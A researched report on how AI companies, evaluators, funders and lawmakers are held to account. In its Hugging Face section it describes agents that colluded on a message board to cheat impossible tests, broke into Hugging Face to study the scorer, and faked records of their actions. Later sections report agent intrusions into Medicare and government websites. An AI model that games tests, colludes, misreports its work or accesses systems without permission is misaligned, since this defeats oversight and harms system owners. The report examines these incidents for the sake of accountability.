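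Some outsiders grade the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Anthropic did well partly because it was relatively open, so the index gives companies a reason to tell outsiders more. But the only penalty for a failing grade is bad publicity.

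Companies are less forthcoming about accidents. Manifold Security, an AI security company that may benefit from alarm about accidents, collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without those details, other companies can't easily tell whether their own agents have the same fault.

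Companies sometimes change their practices when they publish a problem. According to *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026), Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that it had found more cases of its models reaching outside systems during tests. It stopped giving models live internet access in any internal evaluation until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic alone will decide when the monitoring is good enough.

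### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have tested unreleased models for years, usually on the companies' terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that nobody should regard the METR staff's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. The staff had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what they found, and had no formal assurance that their findings would influence the release. By June 2026, METR could publish its results from testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post (METR, 2026).

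The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went much further. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, work in its offices for six days. They read transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they took no payment from OpenAI.

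The investigators found that the attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass and found a message board that other agents had created. Together they worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of what an agent had done, although the investigators found only small trials of the technique.

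Investigators from outside OpenAI checked the evidence, which a company's own report could not offer. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. They reported that nothing important was missing except where they noted it.

The investigators' access still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. At first they had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a much broader set of transcripts. They substantially revised their report each time. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the investigators could not have insisted on more access, and the public would have received a less detailed and probably less accurate account.

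OpenAI also set the period the investigators would examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The agreement did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned repairs would work. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They caught these agents making mistakes, and could not rule out that some had deliberately misled them.

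According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would require running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and a law to require it if companies refuse. The board can demand evidence but can only recommend fixes, so under this model someone else would still have to enforce them.

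### Evaluators who stay

Unlike the investigators in August, the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September should be inside a company before anything goes wrong. They could watch a model develop during training and talk to employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. It recommends starting with how a company monitors its own agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

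Amodei and Altman had both promised to let such evaluators in, and Amodei had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks over terms of access, who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

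On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

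Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. SecureBio is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, but in September it was still working out what Accenture's evaluators could see and how they would report it.

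OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four groups that each have a narrower job:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
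- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this work has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

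Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams as well. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. Transluce, for instance, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms are better on redaction. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

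In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act voluntarily. But he points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to providing that check. At both companies, an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and usually the public, but the published terms give no evaluator the power to delay a model.

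Even with full access, the evaluators' conclusions would be uncertain. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so evaluators might have found no problems in one agent and still not predicted the attack.

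### Who can force a change

Some governments have given themselves powers that no evaluator has. The table compares two American state laws, the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House.

| Measure | Main duties | Outside auditor | Sanction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
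| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required; a state office supervises | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
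| White House Accord | Adopt internal controls; work with an external auditor or evaluator | Chosen by the company | None specified | Signed 29 September 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state penalise them for breaking it. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore have withdrawn its promise to pause if it explained why. The $1 million penalty is also small for a company of Anthropic's size, at about 0.001% of what it raised in November.

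The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict it or take it off the European market. But the EU AI Act does not treat a model as general-purpose while its developer uses it only for research before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attackers was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so it probably fell outside these rules. SB 53 handles this gap better because it also requires large developers to send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

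The White House Accord depends on the companies that signed it. Görgen (2026) explains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the auditor's reports go to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg described as each company's own board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board, so he could replace directors who acted on a report he disliked. No public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. The accord may still have helped. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described its November programme as partly a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

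Courts can also apply older laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and points to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

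If the case goes forward, the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which METR and Redwood could not do. A judge could also order OpenAI to make changes. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began four months after the attack. The state is also seeking $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), but an order to make changes would matter much more than the money. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $200,000, though a court might count violations differently.

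### What employees can reveal

Employees often know about a problem before any inspector does. Görgen cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff warned their managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If this account is right, the company knew about the problem, but the employees who raised it could not make anyone act on it.

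Jacob Coxon made his concerns public when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said neither company was acting responsibly. Researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning, which made it harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. But readers learned his opinion of the companies and little they could check for themselves. Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something may be seriously wrong.

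Whistleblower laws are more useful to someone who has evidence and wants to keep their job. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can deal with it. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger might have to rely on the state's more general employment law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

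It also does not clearly cover conversations with outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. But CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people investigating the Hugging Face attack.

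Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and a company needs to stop employees from giving away secrets. But Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. If so, the dismissals could weaken the company's evaluation programme whatever their cause, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them what is missing from the documents. METR has proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff in private, which would help if the law also protected those staff.

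### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later OpenAI published its new reporting protocol with a list of incidents that omitted this one. It has since apologised.

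At least 72 days passed between the intrusion and the message to the government. That is close to the industry median of 70 days that Manifold found between an incident and its public disclosure. But OpenAI's delay had two parts that need different remedies. The company apparently did not know for at least a month what its agent had done. Once it knew, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the victim, depending on when in August it found out.

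A legal deadline would have done the most to shorten the second part, but the existing deadlines probably did not apply. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which mainly means one that injures people or causes catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Breaking into a health portal would probably not qualify unless something worse followed. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency services office, not the Australians. New York's 72-hour deadline had not taken effect. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but that report goes to European officials.

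A better rule would require a company to notify the owner of any system that its agent enters without permission, wherever the owner is. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have learned of the intrusion one to five weeks earlier. The owner could then check for damage and decide whether to warn patients, without waiting for OpenAI to decide how serious it was.

No reporting deadline would have helped before August, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the intrusion. Evaluators with continuous access to records of its agents' activity might have found it sooner. According to Görgen, researchers at Transluce found other intrusions that the company had missed, in which OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers who look for such intrusions without a company's permission may be taking a legal risk. Disclose.io's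 *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier AI and found that none gave legal protection to security researchers who use AI in their work.

OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion in August, so that month's investigation of the Hugging Face attack might have uncovered it. But the investigation's agreed terms ruled out asking whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. An employee who knew could have alerted Australia, but SB 53 does not protect someone who reports to a foreign government.

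A duty to notify victims would also work badly without inspection. A company that has to report only the intrusions it discovers can avoid embarrassment by not looking very hard. That would be much riskier if inspectors could search the same records.

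## Who holds funders, evaluators and advocacy groups to account?

Whoever pays inspectors could influence what they look for. Outside AI companies, much of the money for AI safety comes from a few rich donors. They fund research, some of the tests of new models, and fellowships that place experts in government. Other donors, including AI companies and their investors, fund election campaigns. None of these groups can order a company to do anything, but a study that nobody funds rarely happens, and a senator may hear about AI mainly from one aide placed by a fellowship.

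### One large funder

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. Rough totals for the main funders suggest that it supplied about 70% of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025.

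Some groups depend heavily on Coefficient. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three. Resolution, a new research organisation, received $160 million. These groups are free to criticise Coefficient, but few other donors could replace grants of that size.

Coefficient has also made its decisions faster, because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Giving up some scrutiny for speed seems reasonable for most research grants, because a bad one mainly wastes money. It is riskier for grants that could speed up the AI race, as Open Philanthropy's $30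 million to OpenAI in 2017 may have done.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna can stop giving if they dislike the results. American law requires charitable money to serve a charitable purpose but largely lets the donor choose which one. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can complain, but she may hesitate because she might need to apply again next year.

Coefficient Giving itself wants this to change, and argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that a wider range of donors would make the field more resilient. More money is coming, but much of it has ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has begun giving large sums. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate shares worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. They need not spend any of this money on AI safety, but even a small part would exceed Coefficient's budget.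 Safety groups could then come to depend on the people whose company they are supposed to judge.

### Fellows in Washington

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced Open Philanthropy's money into Congress. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created the year before. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked in federal departments and at think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded. That spring, Open Philanthropy had given one of these think tanks, RAND, more than $15 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term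 Benefit Trust in September.

Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from bias and privacy. Several experts with Open Philanthropy funding supported government licences for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought these would entrench the leading companies. Moskovitz had invested in one of them, Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest.

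Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that such placements are common. A 1970 law permits them, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct them to particular offices, and several of the offices said elected members made the decisions. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so the placements were not secret.

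But the disclosure was incomplete. Horizon did not answer when Politico asked how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview.

Politico established who paid the fellows, where they worked and how closely their funder was connected to two AI companies, but it did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit Open Philanthropy. The suspicion that donors wanted to profit is also weak, since Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on a profit motive, because a funder with firm views about which dangers matter most gains influence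 when people it pays brief a senator.

This kind of influence appears to last. All the fellows who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations to Horizon. Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Congress could require every fellow to disclose the original source of their salary and bar them from working on bills on which that funder has a position. It could also hire its own experts. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said he hoped it would one day do so, making programmes like his unnecessary.

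### Money in elections

Two networks of political committees have spent heavily to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Their main committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The fundraising totals below come from *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News), and the amounts for the networks' biggest contest come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

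| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Lighter, with one national law | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores, candidate for Congress in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

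The totals depend on what is counted. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Around the middle of the year, Citation Needed, which tracks the spending, put the total for Leading the Future's three main committees at $75.8 million. Affiliated non-profits on both sides can raise money without naming their donors.

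Political spending on AI drew attention more reliably than it won seats. Bores, who had helped write New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June even though his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. During the general election campaign, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." AI committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and Stan reports that most of the Republicans either side supported in the closest races lost.

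Voters decided which candidates won, but they could judge the donors only if they knew who was paying. A Leading the Future committee paid about $372,000 to air an advertisement that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog has alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

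Anthropic, Public First's biggest donor, has been more open, announcing its gifts and the reasons for them. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums against regulation, WYSU (2026) reported. It also stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That limit is weaker than it sounds, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic is also helping to choose the people who will regulate it, even if it wants them to be strict.

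Federal law requires super PACs to report their donors and spending. The advocacy group Demand Progress used those reports to build a public tracker of the races in which Leading the Future had spent money, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* describes. A similar tracker of grants to AI safety groups could not be as complete, because Coefficient's public database lists many of its grants but not all.

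### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its named supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient. It also earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could stop supplying these tokens or refuse access to its unreleased models.

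The companies already have some say over what METR publishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR explained that each company could approve or reject the publication of its own non-public evidence.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research, which now has people working inside OpenAI, charges the companies it evaluates. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a market rate, turns down fees that depend on the result, and accepts no other grants or investments from those companies. Employees with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. METR's approach gives better protection against a client who threatens to stop paying. But an invoice at least records how much money is involved, whereas METR's list of supporters doesn't give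 the value of the free tokens it receives.

People also move among the funders, evaluators and companies. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in 2025. Ajeya Cotra went from Open Philanthropy to METR. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR must hire researchers who might otherwise work for frontier developers. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

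The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how indirect financial ties can be. OpenAI paid the investigators nothing, but one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood, which depends on money from Moskovitz, an early investor in OpenAI's main rival. Nobody has shown that this affected the findings, and few people have the skill to do such work. Readers should still know about investigators' ties to a company's competitors as well as to the company itself.

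METR promises that its assessments will disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But METR says its confidentiality policy also covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies, and some of that information may never become public, so outsiders have to trust METR to apply the disclosure rule well.

### What financial auditors have that evaluators lack

Financial auditors have an obvious conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, and members of the audit team must generally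 wait a year before taking a senior financial job with the client. The client's independent directors choose the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them.

Evaluators could copy some of this themselves. A waiting period before staff could join a company they had assessed would be simple, but it might lead scarce researchers to skip evaluators and join the companies directly. Universities have a less restrictive method. MIT (2017) requires researchers to disclose outside interests and makes an official, advised by a committee, responsible for handling conflicts, so that researchers do not judge their own.

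The biggest difference between financial auditors and AI evaluators is that a listed company must have an audit. An auditor who writes a damaging report may lose the client, but the client still has to find another auditor. Frontier developers in the United States can usually do without an evaluator. If the law required an assessment, and the companies paid into a common fund that assigned evaluators to them, an evaluator would have much less reason to please any one company.

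### The donor nobody questioned

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt because it could not return its customers' deposits. A jury later convicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and his foundation had promised well over $100 million in grants that year, some of it for AI safety.

Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, had proposed reforms nine months earlier. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she recalls spending an hour in William MacAskill's office arguing that a few people should not make the movement's riskiest decisions alone. MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was also an adviser to Bankman-Fried's foundation. He told her that the leaders held a range of opinions, and she says they adopted none of her suggestions. One member had written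 to her that about ten people controlled nearly all of the movement's resources.

Cremer's written list, *EA Structural Reforms*, proposed that organisations protect whistleblowers, publish their sources of funding and report conflicts of interest in grants. Each would halve its reliance on the movement's own donors within five years. Members would eventually make funding decisions together, after small trials. In the meantime, a random sample of members would review the decisions of an existing committee. Cremer also suggested paying for a separate foundation to investigate the movement.

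She argues that whistleblower incentives and democratic control of grants would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried. The case for the whistleblower scheme is strong. *Time* magazine later reported that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years before the collapse, and a formal channel might have made those warnings harder to ignore. Relying less on one circle of donors would also have limited the damage. Letting members vote on grants seems less relevant, because the problem was the source of the money and members would only have decided how to spend it.

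None of this would necessarily have exposed the fraud, which professional investors also missed. Cremer accepts that standard measures can fail, and notes that Enron had thorough reporting of conflicts, which its managers evaded. She claims only that a movement should be able to misjudge a person without suffering a disaster. AI safety is still exposed to that kind of mistake because Coefficient provides such a large share of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune does not rest on customers' deposits, but they could lose interest or change their minds.

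### Which remedies give outsiders power

If funders published every grant and the reasons for it, journalists and rival researchers could find favouritism. Refusals matter as much, because they determine which ideas disappear. A funder could let an outside panel read a sample of rejected applications, much as Cremer proposed for the movement's members. The funder could ignore a panel that can only comment. The panel would have some power if it could send a few rejected applications back for different staff to decide again.

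Having several funders gives power to grant applicants, because a researcher who offends one funder can apply to another, provided the funders do not all consult the same advisers. It does not directly give any power to members of the public who think researchers across the field are asking the wrong questions.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues for bringing in the public. Researchers, executives and officials have long discussed AI safety among themselves, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. The article contends that this left an opening for industry lobbyists and angry populists. In March a protest outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people. Customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over companies than researchers do, and they worry about jobs, children and data centres. The article argues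 that safety advocates should take up those worries and give up some control over their message.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up every issue could stop campaigning on the danger of extinction, which ranks last among the public's concerns about AI in a poll the article cites. Advocates might also lose their credibility as experts. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Both points are plausible, but they concern how advocates can win. For accountability, it also matters what new supporters could do if the leaders ignored them.

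People on a mailing list or in a crowd have little power beyond the choice to leave. Michels found that even paying members often end up following their officials. Members of the Sierra Club have more power because they elect its directors. In 2004, candidates who wanted the club to campaign against immigration ran for its board, which is roughly the kind of capture Leicht fears. The members voted them down by a wide margin. An AI safety group that adopted such elections would take a similar risk, but its members could replace its leaders.
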